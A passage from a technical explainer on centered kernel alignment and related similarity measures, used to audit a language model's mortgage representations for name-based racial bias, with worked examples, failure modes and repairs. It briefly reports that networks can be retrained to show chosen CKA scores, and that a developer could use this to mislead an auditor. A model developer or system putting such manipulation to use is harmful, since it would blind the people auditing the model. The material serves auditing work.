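*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that this is the cosine of the angle between the two centered matrices. It ranges from 0 to 1.

This example uses three mortgage applications and a single number for each activation, so the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Subtracting the average activation before step 2 has the same effect as centering the matrices in step 3, and is easier.

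| | Weak | Middling | Strong | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated name | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| The same, centered | −3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Black-associated name | 10 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| The same, centered | −2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Under the White-associated name, the middling application is close to the strong one. Under the Black-associated name, it is close to the weak one. The inner products of the centered activations are:

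| Pair of applications | *K* | *L* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak with itself | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| Middling with itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong with itself | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Weak and middling | −3 | 2 | −6 |
| Weak and strong | −6 | −6 | 36 |
| Middling and strong | 2 | −3 | −6 |

Each of the last three rows appears twice in the full matrix, so the products add up to 121. Both matrices have length √196 = 14, so CKA is 121/196, or 0.62. If the middling application's activation had been 14 instead of 11 under the Black-associated name, all three activations would have moved by 10, and CKA would have been 1.

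With one coordinate, CKA is just the squared correlation between the two versions. With many coordinates, it equals

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

for centered *X* and *Y*, where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared inner products between every coordinate in one version and every coordinate in the other. The two formulas always agree, so the auditor can use whichever has the smaller matrices. For the mortgage data, the first needs 1,500 × 1,500 matrices and the second needs 3,840 × 3,840.

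Kornblith and colleagues also tried replacing the inner product with the exponential similarity function often used in MMD, which gives more weight to close neighbors when its width σ is small. The results were similar to those of linear CKA in most of their experiments, so the linear version became the default.

### What leaves CKA unchanged

CKA stays exactly the same if either set of activations is rotated, reflected or multiplied by a constant, or if the same vector is added to every activation in the set. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to ignore rotation, reflection and scaling because they were comparing separately trained networks, which can hold the same information along different axes and at different scales.

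Kornblith and colleagues argued against using measures that ignore more differences than this. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, also ignores any stretching of individual directions, as long as no direction collapses entirely. They proved that a measure with this property can't distinguish between any two sets of activations that have at least as many dimensions as prompts, provided neither set is degenerate. The mortgage data have more dimensions than prompt pairs, so CCA would give a perfect score regardless of how changing the names affected the activations.

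The three changes that CKA ignores can matter in an audit. Suppose that the standard deviation across applications is twice as large along a credit direction as along an income direction, and that the two are uncorrelated. If changing the name halves only the standard deviation along the credit direction, CKA is 5/√34, or 0.86. If it halves both, CKA is 1, although the model now distinguishes less between applicants on both credit and income.

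CKA's insensitivity to reflection is a more serious problem. Suppose the Black-associated names had produced 5, 1 and 0 for the weak, middling and strong applications, instead of 10, 11 and 15. The distances between applications would be the same as under the White-associated names, so CKA would be 1, even though the weak application would now have the highest value and the strong one the lowest. If a later layer turned high values into approvals, the model would now approve the weak application. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) warns against applying such measures to a model's outputs for a similar reason. A measure that ignores the order of the coordinates would treat two models as equivalent even if they were fully confident in opposite answers.

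### Comparing distances, rotations and neighbors

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also compares patterns of similarity, but it correlates them instead of taking their cosine. The auditor lists the distances between all pairs of prompts in each version, with each pair counted once, and correlates the two lists. For 1,500 applications, each list has 1,124,250 entries. In the three-application example, the distances are 4 (weak to middling), 5 (weak to strong) and 1 (middling to strong) in one version and 1, 5 and 4 in the other. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.5.

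With Euclidean distances and a rank correlation, RSA ignores the same three changes as CKA, as well as any change in the distances that keeps their order. The original neuroscience version used Pearson correlations between activations instead of distances, and rotation changes those correlations. A common shift leaves this version unaffected only if the shift adds the same amount to every coordinate, though the survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists it as unaffected without that condition. Auditors should therefore state which similarity measure they used, because it affects what the score can detect.

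Orthogonal Procrustes distance compares the activations themselves, after rotating one set to fit the other as closely as possible:

*d*² = min ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖\*

Here *Q* ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches each direction. In the example, the centered activations give 14 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 6. Researchers often also divide each set by its overall length, so *d*² lies between 0 and 2. In the example, this gives 2 − 2 × 11/14, or about 0.43. Without centering and normalizing, the distance also reflects shifts and changes of scale, which may be what an auditor wants. The survey also shows that the Procrustes distance between two random sets grows with the number of dimensions, so a raw value is hard to interpret without a baseline.

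Mutual nearest neighbors is the simplest of these measures. For each prompt, the auditor finds the *k* closest other prompts in each version and computes the share that appear in both lists, then averages over prompts:

*s* = average over *i* of |*N*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵧ(*i*)| / *k*

With *k* = 1 in the example, the strong and weak applications both have the middling one as their nearest neighbor in both versions. The middling application's nearest neighbor changes from the strong application to the weak one, so the score is 2/3.

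If the rows of one matrix were shuffled at random, each neighbor in one version would have a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being a neighbor in the other. That chance is 1/2 in the example, so 2/3 is not far above chance. For 1,500 applications with *k* = 10, it is 0.7%. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) checked the formula on an image-and-text model with *n* = 5,000 and *k* = 50. The formula gives 0.010002, and the average over 256 random re-pairings was 0.010004.

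The score depends heavily on *k* and *n*. It approaches 1 as *k* approaches the size of the set (*Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) reported that better language models share more neighbors with vision models on a set of 1,024 images and captions, but *Back into Plato's Cave* found that this trend weakens on larger sets. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop in scores on larger sets at least partly to the fixed *k*. In a larger set, the ten nearest neighbors are closer together, so the score tests finer distinctions. Auditors comparing sets of different sizes should therefore keep *k*/*n* roughly constant.

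*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* introduced CKNNA, which restricts CKA to close neighbors. It is calculated like CKA, but counts the product *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ only if *j* is among the *k* nearest neighbors of *i* in both versions. When *k* covers the whole set, CKNNA is the same as ordinary CKA, and when *k* is small, it behaves much like mutual nearest neighbors. Unlike mutual nearest neighbors, it also takes account of how similar the neighbors are.

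The table shows which changes affect each measure's score. "Same" means the score does not change, and "rotation" includes reflection. Both versions of RSA use a rank correlation.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Common shift | Divergence it detects | Divergence it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Same | Changes in the largest differences between prompts | Changes along directions with little variance |
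| RSA with Euclidean distances | Same | Same | Same | Changes in which pairs are closest or furthest apart | Changes in distance that keep the order |
| RSA with Pearson correlations | Changes | Same | Usually changes | Changes in the order of the correlations | Changes in the length of single activations |
| Procrustes, raw | Same | Changes | Changes | Any difference that a rotation can't remove | Rotations that later layers would notice |
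| Procrustes, centered and normalized | Same | Same | Same | Changes in relative position, large or moderate | Shifts and overall shrinkage |
| Mutual nearest neighbors (Euclidean) | Same | Same | Same | Prompts that gain or lose close neighbors | Rearrangement that keeps the same neighbors |
| CKNNA, centered first | Same | Same | Same | Changes in similarity among close neighbors | Changes among distant prompts |

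If CKA is exactly 1, all the distances match up to a constant factor, so RSA with Euclidean distances is perfect and every prompt keeps its neighbors. The reverse doesn't hold, because stretching distances unevenly without changing their order keeps every neighbor but can lower CKA, as Shi and colleagues point out. A CKA of 0.99 doesn't guarantee the same neighbors either, since two very similar applications can swap positions while barely changing the score.

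A single score also doesn't show which applications moved. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) uses a version of CKA that scores each item separately, by taking the cosine between its rows of *K* and *L*. In the example, the weak and strong applications each score 0.79 and the middling one scores −0.79. An auditor could use these scores to find the kinds of applicants whose position depends most on the name.

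### How the measures perform against behavior

An arrangement score is useful only if it responds to differences that affect what a model does. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) were among the first to test this systematically, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They used versions of BERT as their language models, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the method still applies. They gradually deleted the smaller principal components from a BERT layer and called the change detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random starts.

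CKA detected the change in the last layer only after 97% of the components had been deleted, when the accuracy of a probe for film-review sentiment had already fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance detected it at about 85% of the components, when the probe's accuracy was 70%, and a weighted form of CCA detected it at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. But the same form of CCA did badly in another test, which compared two BERT models with different random initializations. It rated the two models' seventh layers as further apart than one model's seventh layer and any other layer of that same model.

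Ding and colleagues attribute CKA's result to its use of squared spreads. Suppose the activations for the first version of the prompts have a spread of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and those for the second version keep the first spread but have none along the second direction. CKA is 0.99995, while the normalized Procrustes distance is about 0.1 out of a maximum of 1.41. Holmström and colleagues found layers in Qwen3-8B where two directions hold nearly all the variance, so a CKA score at such layers mostly reflects those two directions.

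They then correlated each measure with differences in accuracy across several collections of models. CKA had the highest correlations when the models differed in layer and random start, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 on two language tasks. The weighted CCA had the highest when they deleted components (0.87, compared with 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA). Procrustes was never first in these tests but was always close, and it had the highest average correlation across the language tests. On the hardest set, where models differed in both their initial training and their fine-tuning, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25.

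*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison, covering 24 measures, six tests and 14 architectures. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. The table gives the results for BERT on film reviews. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other three are scores for how well each measure tells groups of models apart, where 1 is perfect. The Jaccard measure is a variant of mutual nearest neighbors that divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct neighbors in the two lists combined.

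| What the measure should reflect | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| Differences in individual predictions | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Training on randomized labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Reliance on shortcuts in the data | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Training on altered text | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
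| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The shortcut test is the closest to a bias audit. Some of the models were trained on data with an artificial clue that gave away the answer, which they could rely on much as a lending model might rely on a name. Of these four measures, the neighbor measure was the best at separating models by how much they relied on the clue, and CKA was the worst. For language models in general, the benchmark paper still recommends CKA or distance correlation, a related measure based on Euclidean distances. That recommendation is based only on final-layer activations from BERT, its variant ALBERT and one newer model, SmolLM2-1.7B.

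The survey by Klabunde and colleagues collects the results of these and other tests, and no measure is clearly best across them. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which reran the ReSi tests, likewise describes performance as "very task-dependent."

Similarity scores depend on the inputs as well as the measure. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. Models with more similar activations tended to have more similar accuracy on datasets from a single domain, but this relationship was very weak on specialized datasets such as medical images. Linear CKA, its exponential version and RSA gave similar results, so changing the measure would not have removed the difference between datasets. An auditor shouldn't assume that a given score means the same thing for mortgage prompts and résumé prompts.

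Model stitching tests behavior more directly. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another with a simple trained layer, then check whether the combination still performs the task. But Smith and colleagues showed in 2025 that networks trained to rely on different visual cues can still stitch together well. To address this, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose training the connecting layer on generated images that the first network represents almost identically to real ones, though they can look quite different. If the second network relies on cues that the first does not use, the combination performs worse. They tested this only on image classifiers, but other kinds of systems can also be compatible without using the same information.

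A name audit needs no connecting layer, because both activations come from the same network. The auditor can put one prompt's activation directly into the model's run on the other prompt and see whether the decision changes.

### Two models, or one model and two sets of prompts

Nearly all of this work compares different networks on the same inputs, as Nayeem and Rafiei did when they used CKA to compare how 17 models arrange first names. A counterfactual audit uses the same formulas to compare one network on two sets of inputs, so its scores mean something different.

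Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) give an example of the first use in *Bias Similarity Measurement*. They compared 30 models from the LLaMA, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families on more than a million prompts from tests of social bias. Each comparison used six measures, including accuracy, a bias score, and the share of a base model's biased answers that became "unknown" after instruction tuning (training to follow instructions). Only CKA used activations. They conclude that instruction tuning mainly makes models decline to answer and does little to change their internal representations.

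A high CKA in that study means that two models' activations for the same prompts are arranged in a similar way. It doesn't show that either model treats demographic groups alike, and two equally biased models could score 1. CKA would also stay at 1 if tuning added the same vector to every prompt's activation, even if that vector made "unknown" more likely. The finding that tuning preserves representations therefore applies only to how they are arranged.

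Jeong and colleagues needed a measure that ignores rotation, because two separately trained models have no common axes. Within one model, the axes are the same for both sets of names, and later layers read activations along fixed directions. Ignoring rotation is then a drawback, and the auditor can avoid it by working with the difference vectors *d*ᵢ directly. Their total squared length splits into two parts:

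Σ ‖*d*ᵢ‖² = *n*‖*d̄*‖² + Σ ‖*d*ᵢ − *d̄*‖²

where *d̄* is the average difference vector. The first part is the common shift, which CKA ignores. The second is everything that varies from one application to another. In the three-application example, the differences are 10, 7 and 10, with an average of 9, so the split is 249 = 243 + 6. The common shift accounts for 98% of the total, and the CKA of 0.62 depends entirely on the other 2%.

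The second part equals the squared Procrustes distance on centered data if no rotation improves the fit, as in this example. If the squared distance is much smaller than the second part, much of the change in arrangement is a rotation, which CKA also does not detect.

A counterfactual audit also needs a different baseline. When researchers compare two models, they often shuffle the rows of one matrix to find the score that unrelated arrangements would produce. In a counterfactual audit, almost any score will exceed that baseline, because matching rows describe the same application. For example, if the differences between applications along one direction are ten times as large as the effects of individual names, the correlation is about 0.99 and CKA is 0.98, even when the name effects in the two versions are unrelated.

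Placebo swaps give a more useful baseline. The auditor fills in the same applications with two different sets of White-associated names and computes the score between them, then repeats this with other names to get a range of scores. A score between White-associated and Black-associated names is evidence that the change of group rearranges the applications only if it falls below this range.

Both comparisons need to assign names in the same way. Suppose the model places all the Emily applications together. Changing every Emily to Lakisha can keep the group together and the score high, while changing the Emilys to a mixture of names breaks up the group and lowers the score, even when all the new names are White-associated.

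## Where centered kernel alignment misleads, and the repairs

CKA can understate or overstate divergence. It can be exactly 1 when changing the applicants' names has turned approvals into denials, and close to 0 when the representation of only one application out of thousands has moved. Most of these failures can be repaired, but repairing one can make another worse.

### A shift shared by every prompt

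Suppose changing the name adds the same vector *v* to the activation for every application, so *y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *v*. The average moves by *v* too, and subtracting it cancels the shift:

*y*ᵢ − *ȳ* = (*x*ᵢ + *v*) − (*x̄* + *v*) = *x*ᵢ − *x̄*

The centered activations are the same in both versions, so *K* and *L* are the same matrix:

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*K*ᵢⱼ / (√Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · √Σ *K*ᵢⱼ²) = 1

This is true however large the shift is.

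A uniform shift is also the simplest way for a model to disadvantage a group. At the last layer, the gap between the scores for A and B is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, apart from some rescaling, so a uniform shift changes the gap by roughly the same amount for every applicant. If three applications have gaps of 2, 0.5 and −1 under White-associated names, and the shift lowers each gap by 1, the second applicant goes from approval to denial while CKA stays at 1.

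Centering removes the mean shift between two sets of activations. Within one model, that shift is part of the difference between the sets, because later layers can respond to it just as they can to a rotation. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which uses CKA to compare a model's "fast" and "slow" thinking on the tokens of the same questions, instead treats removing the shift as an advantage that makes the measure more robust. Klabunde and colleagues point out that shifting a set of activations preserves the distances within it but not the angles, so treating the shifted set as equivalent makes sense only if the angles don't matter.

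A better repair than leaving out the centering step is to report the length of the average difference vector and its sign-flip test next to CKA, because centering discards that vector. Leaving out centering doesn't solve the problem because CKA uses only inner products within each version, never between versions. Without centering, the large component that all texts share would make these inner products nearly equal, and CKA would be close to 1 for almost any two sets.

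### Too few prompts for the number of dimensions

CKA can also be close to 1 for two sets of activations that have nothing to do with each other. Take two sets of *n* activations with *d* coordinates each, and draw every coordinate independently from a standard normal distribution. A sensible measure would give about 0. The inner products behave as follows:

- Each diagonal entry of *K* or *L* is the squared length of one activation, which is about *d*.
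- Each entry off the diagonal is the dot product of two unrelated activations. It averages 0, and its square averages *d*.
- In the numerator of CKA, the *n* diagonal products add up to about *nd*², while the other products cancel on average.
- In the denominator, each matrix has a squared length of about *nd*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*d*.

Dividing gives

CKA ≈ *nd*² / [*nd*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*d*] = *d* / (*d* + *n* − 1)

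For 100 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, this is 4,096/4,195, or 0.976. Centering makes almost no difference. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites a formula from earlier statistical work that has *n* + 1 in place of *n* − 1, which also gives 0.976.

Unrelated sets of activations score high because vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so both similarity matrices are mostly diagonal. The diagonals agree because every activation is similar to itself. Scores for related sets are inflated too. If each coordinate in one set is correlated with its counterpart in the other strongly enough that CKA would be 0.5 with unlimited data, 100 prompts give about 0.988. With that many prompts, scores range only from 0.976 for unrelated sets to 1 for identical ones.

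Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the inflation. The participation ratio measures the effective number of dimensions:

*D* = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th principal component. *D* equals *d* if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if a single direction holds all of it. The derivation works the same way for uneven variances, with *D* in place of *d*. The table shows the score that two unrelated sets would get on average.

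| Prompts | *D* = 20 | *D* = 768 | *D* = 3,840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 1,500 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The mortgage experiment had 1,500 pairs and 3,840 dimensions, so the inflation could range from negligible to severe, depending on *D*. Standardizing the coordinates or removing the top principal components usually raises *D*. Both are remedies for rogue dimensions, the few coordinates that dominate cosine similarity, so an auditor who uses either remedy can cause this inflation.

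The repair is to take the diagonals out. Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA that Kornblith and colleagues added to an updated version of their paper. The auditor sets the diagonal of each matrix of inner products to 0, then centers the remaining entries with slightly different weights:

*K̃*ᵢⱼ = *k*ᵢⱼ − *r*ᵢ/(*n* − 2) − *r*ⱼ/(*n* − 2) + *t*/[(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)], for *i* ≠ *j*

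Here *k*ᵢⱼ is the inner product of activations *i* and *j*, *r*ᵢ is the sum of row *i*, and *t* is the sum of the whole matrix. The diagonal of *K̃* stays at 0. Debiased CKA is the cosine between *K̃* and the matching matrix for the other version. In the example with 100 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, debiased CKA would usually be within 0.03 of 0.

Murphy and colleagues compared ordinary and debiased CKA on random matrices with 1,024 rows. One matrix had 1,024 columns and the other had between 10 and 250,000. Ordinary CKA rose as the second matrix gained columns (their formula implies from about 0.07 to 0.71), while debiased CKA stayed near 0. They also compared layers of image networks with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 images. When they shuffled the scans so they no longer matched the images, ordinary CKA hardly fell. Debiased CKA fell to 0, and for the unshuffled scans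 it was positive mainly in early visual areas. A researcher using only ordinary CKA could have reported a strong match between networks and brains that was mostly an artefact.

Some recent work on language models uses the correction. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) uses debiased CKA to compare GPT-2 with a smaller model trained to imitate it, based on 768-dimensional activations from 1,000 texts. With ordinary CKA, unrelated activations of that size could score as high as 0.43.

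Debiased CKA can be negative, which can confuse readers who expect a score between 0 and 1. It also needs at least four prompts. With three, as in the earlier worked example, the new centering sets every entry to 0. The correction also assumes that prompts are sampled independently. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) notes this assumption for the underlying statistic. The mortgage prompts break it because they reuse 15 names per side. Debiasing doesn't fix the other failures, so a uniform shift still gives a score of 1.

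### Outliers and shifted groups

One unusual prompt can determine the CKA score. Suppose five applications have the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 under both sets of names, so CKA is 1. If the middle value becomes 100 under one set of names, CKA falls to 0.001, although the other four values stay the same.

An outlier in both versions has the opposite effect. If four applications have the values 1, 1, −1 and −1 in one version and 1, −1, 1 and −1 in the other, the two sets of values are uncorrelated and CKA is 0. Adding a fifth application with the value 100 in both versions raises CKA to 0.999.

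Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of the first result. They took two identical sets of activations and moved part of one set further and further in a single direction. If only one activation moves, and it started at a typical distance from the average, CKA approaches

√*D* / (*n* − 1)

where *D* is again the participation ratio. With 1,500 prompts and *D* = 100, the limit is 0.007. The theorem also covers moving a whole group. In one test they drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away from the other. The arrangement within each cube stayed the same, but CKA soon fell below 0.2. The version of CKA with an exponential similarity function also dropped, except with a narrow width that made it a less informative measure in general.

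The same happened in a trained image classifier. Moving the representations of one class away from the others, in a direction that kept the classes separable, drove CKA towards 0, even though one simple classifier could still sort the images with over 90% accuracy both before and after the move. Moving a single image out of 10,000 could also lower CKA sharply, but only if it was moved very far.

Davari and colleagues' last experiment is the most worrying for an auditor who didn't train the model. They retrained a network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs nearly the same. The heatmap of scores took the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, while accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. In one of the manipulated networks, training had moved part of a single class away from everything else, which is consistent with the theorem. A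 developer who knew that an auditor would use CKA could in principle do something similar. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that these problems may never arise in many applications.

Outliers also occur naturally. In large image networks, many consecutive layers can have CKA scores near 1 with each other. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced this pattern to a small group of images with very large activations. The images shared a simple feature, such as a blue background in one training run and a white background in another. Removing the most influential 10% of images eliminated the pattern in all three runs of one network, and in one of those runs removing 1% was enough.

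The counterpart in language models is the first token. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) initially averaged activations over all tokens and got a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs. One early token had such a large activation that it dominated the average whatever the text, so the study excluded the first position. It links the problem to the known phenomena of "massive activations," which occur at a few fixed positions, and "attention sinks," which are initial tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content.

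The effect of the large first-token activation on a counterfactual audit depends on what each matrix row represents. If each row is the activation at a final token, the first token does not directly distort CKA. If every token has its own row, the first tokens become shared outliers. They come before the changed name, so their activations are identical in both versions and push CKA towards 1. If each row is an average over a prompt's tokens, the large activation is divided by the number of tokens. Its contribution then varies with prompt length, and CKA may mostly compare prompt lengths.

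The massive values are also concentrated in a few coordinates. In the five models that *LastOPD* (2026) examined, the largest coordinate was on average 32 to 83 times the size of the median one. That study computed CKA between layers with all coordinates, then again without the largest 1%. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares a model's activations on clean and altered prompts. It finds the five coordinates with the highest variance in the clean activations and drops them from both sets.

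An auditor can find influential prompts by removing one prompt at a time from both versions and recomputing the score. If the score changes a lot, the auditor should read the prompts responsible and report the score with and without them. A few applications whose representations change a lot when the name changes may be data errors, or they may be the cases in which race matters most.

### Directions with large variance

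Even without outliers, CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. Nguyen and colleagues write it as

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ⟨*u*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ⟩² / (√Σ λᵢ² · √Σ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th principal component of the first set, and *u*ᵢ lists the prompts' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. For the second set, the same quantities are μⱼ and *w*ⱼ. The squared inner product of *u*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ measures how similarly the two components order and space the prompts. Each match is weighted by the product of the two variances, so a pair of components that each have 1% of their set's top variance counts one ten-thousandth as much as an equally well matched top pair.

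This weighting is why Ding and colleagues could delete most of BERT's smaller components before CKA detected the change. Scrambling a small component affects CKA just as little. If changing the name shuffled the applicants' positions along a credit direction with a variance of 1 but left unchanged their positions along a loan-size direction with a variance of 100, CKA would be 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. If the loan-size direction were removed from both versions, CKA would approach 0 as the number of prompts grew.

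Recomputing the score without the top component is therefore a useful check. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen and colleagues found that removing the top component nearly eliminated the blocks of similar layers. Each layer in those blocks still applied its own nonlinear transformation, so the layers were not redundant copies.

Removing components risks deleting the attribute itself, and it also raises *D*, which inflates ordinary CKA. The auditor should use the debiased version after any removal and report the score for several numbers of removed components. A score that stays high throughout is better evidence of an unchanged arrangement than one that is high only before the top component is removed.

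### Irrelevant variation

CKA can also be low when both versions contain the same information. Suppose the activations in one version vary equally in four directions. The other version has the same four directions plus 96 more that vary by the same amount but have nothing to do with the first version. With many prompts, CKA is

4 / (√4 · √100) = 0.2

although the second version contains everything in the first.

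In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to make networks solve a task differently from a reference network by penalizing similarity during training. They proved that if the reference uses *k* dimensions, a network could keep the old solution and still lower CKA to at most about √(*k*/*n*), where *n* is the number of samples, by adding enough irrelevant activity. RSA, a similar measure, has the same loophole.

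Their alternative is linear prediction, which measures how well a weighted combination of one version's coordinates reproduces the other version. Predicting the clean version from the noisy one still works perfectly, because the noisy version contains all four original directions, but predicting in the other direction fails. An auditor can run both predictions to learn which version has the extra variation, but should test them on applications not used to fit them. With more dimensions than prompts, a linear fit can reproduce almost anything in its training data.

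Wording is a common source of such variation in prompts. Kutlu studied it with image captions, since people describe the same picture in different words. He models a caption's activation as a part that depends on the picture plus a part specific to the wording. If each set averages the activations of *r* captions per picture, then

observed CKA = CKA\* × *A*ₓ × *A*ᵧ, with *A* = ‖*B*‖ / ‖*B* + *W*/*r*‖

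CKA\* is the score without wording noise, and *B* and *W* are the covariances of the parts that depend on the picture and the wording, respectively. If *W* equals *B* in both sets, using one caption gives *A* = 0.5 for each, so the observed score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of CKA\*. Averaging four captions raises *A* to 0.8 and the observed score to 64% of CKA\*.

Kutlu used the model to predict, from only two captions per video clip, the scores obtained by averaging 6, 12 and 18 captions. The mean error was at most 0.004. The correction also changed how the language models ranked against a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters. The encoder had scored higher than every 7-billion-parameter language model tested, but after the correction it scored lower than the Pythia family on the video data.

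An auditor could write each mortgage application in several ways and average the activations before computing CKA. The formula assumes the wording noise in the two versions is unrelated, so each set of names would need its own paraphrases. Ordinary counterfactual pairs use the same wording in both versions, which raises the score instead of lowering it as unrelated noise would.

### Prompts that already resemble each other

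Two prompts with similar wording tend to have similar activations in any network, whatever it has learned. They therefore produce large entries in the same places in *K* and *L*, and the two matrices agree. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this effect in image networks in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two useless networks by adding large random noise to every weight of a trained one. CKA between the first layers of the two noisy networks, measured on 20 images, was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between the original network and a copy fine-tuned on similar images.

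Davari and colleagues found something similar when they compared a normally trained image classifier with one trained on random labels and with an untrained network. CKA was high between the networks' early layers, though their features looked completely different.

Cui and colleagues correct for this by regression:

1. Compute a matrix *K*⁰ of similarities between the raw inputs.
2. Find the multiple of *K*⁰ that best fits *K*, which is α = Σ *K*⁰ᵢⱼ*K*ᵢⱼ / Σ (*K*⁰ᵢⱼ)².
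3. Subtract it, leaving *K* − α*K*⁰, and do the same for *L*.
4. Remove the negative eigenvalues of what is left, so that each result is again a valid similarity matrix, and rescale it.
5. Compute CKA from the two results.

A simplified example with three pairs of prompts shows the effect of the subtraction. Let the input similarities be 4, 1 and 1, the entries of *K* be 8, 3 and 1, and the entries of *L* be 8, 1 and 3. The cosine between *K* and *L* is 70/74, or 0.95. The best multiple α of the input similarities is 2 for both, and subtracting 8, 2 and 2 leaves 0, 1 and −1 for *K* and 0, −1 and 1 for *L*. The cosine between these remainders is −1, so the two versions agreed only in the part explained by the input similarities.

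The correction lowered CKA from 0.99 to 0.43 for the two useless networks and from 0.95 to 0.72 for the original and fine-tuned networks, so the related networks now had the higher score. In a larger test, the researchers checked whether 50 pairs of properly trained networks scored significantly higher than pairs of random ones. Averaged over eight blocks of layers, 24% of the trained pairs did so with ordinary CKA and 50% with the corrected version. The advantage was smaller (41% against 51%) when they made the random networks by shuffling a trained network's weights, which keeps the weights at a realistic size. In the deeper blocks, no more than a few trained pairs scored significantly higher with either version.

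The correction takes little extra time. Cui and colleagues measured about 0.4 seconds more per layer for two XLM-RoBERTa language models and 3,000 sentences. Choosing *K*⁰ is harder for text, because prompts have no raw form as obvious as an image's pixels. One option is to average each prompt's token vectors before the first layer, separately for each set of names. The result depends on that choice and on the assumption that input similarity has a linear effect. Cui and colleagues checked this assumption on an image network, but it may not hold for prompts.

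Better prompts can sometimes replace the correction. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the same abstract rules in two vocabularies with no words in common, then computes CKA between the two sets of activations, so shared words can't explain a high score. An auditor could similarly describe the applications in one style for one set of names and in another style for the other. But the style would then differ along with the name, so the audit would also need a comparison in which only the style changes.

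Neither approach makes CKA a test of racial bias. Both versions of a mortgage application contain the same income and credit score, and a model that uses those facts will arrange the applications similarly under both sets of names. This similarity comes from those facts, so removing the effect of the wording doesn't remove it.

### Reporting the best layer

Researchers often compute CKA for every pair of layers in two models and report the highest score. The highest of many scores is larger than a typical one even if the models are unrelated. For example, two 48-layer models have 2,304 pairs of layers. If the scores were independent, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest would average about 0.17. Scores from neighboring layers are correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers.

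*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines this effect together with the inflation from having few samples and many dimensions. The two compound in larger models, which are usually both wider and deeper. Wider models have higher chance scores at every pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from, so larger models can appear more similar to other models just because of their size.

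Their solution is to calibrate the score by permutation:

1. Compute the statistic to report, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's activations, so that they no longer match the other model's inputs, using the same order for every layer.
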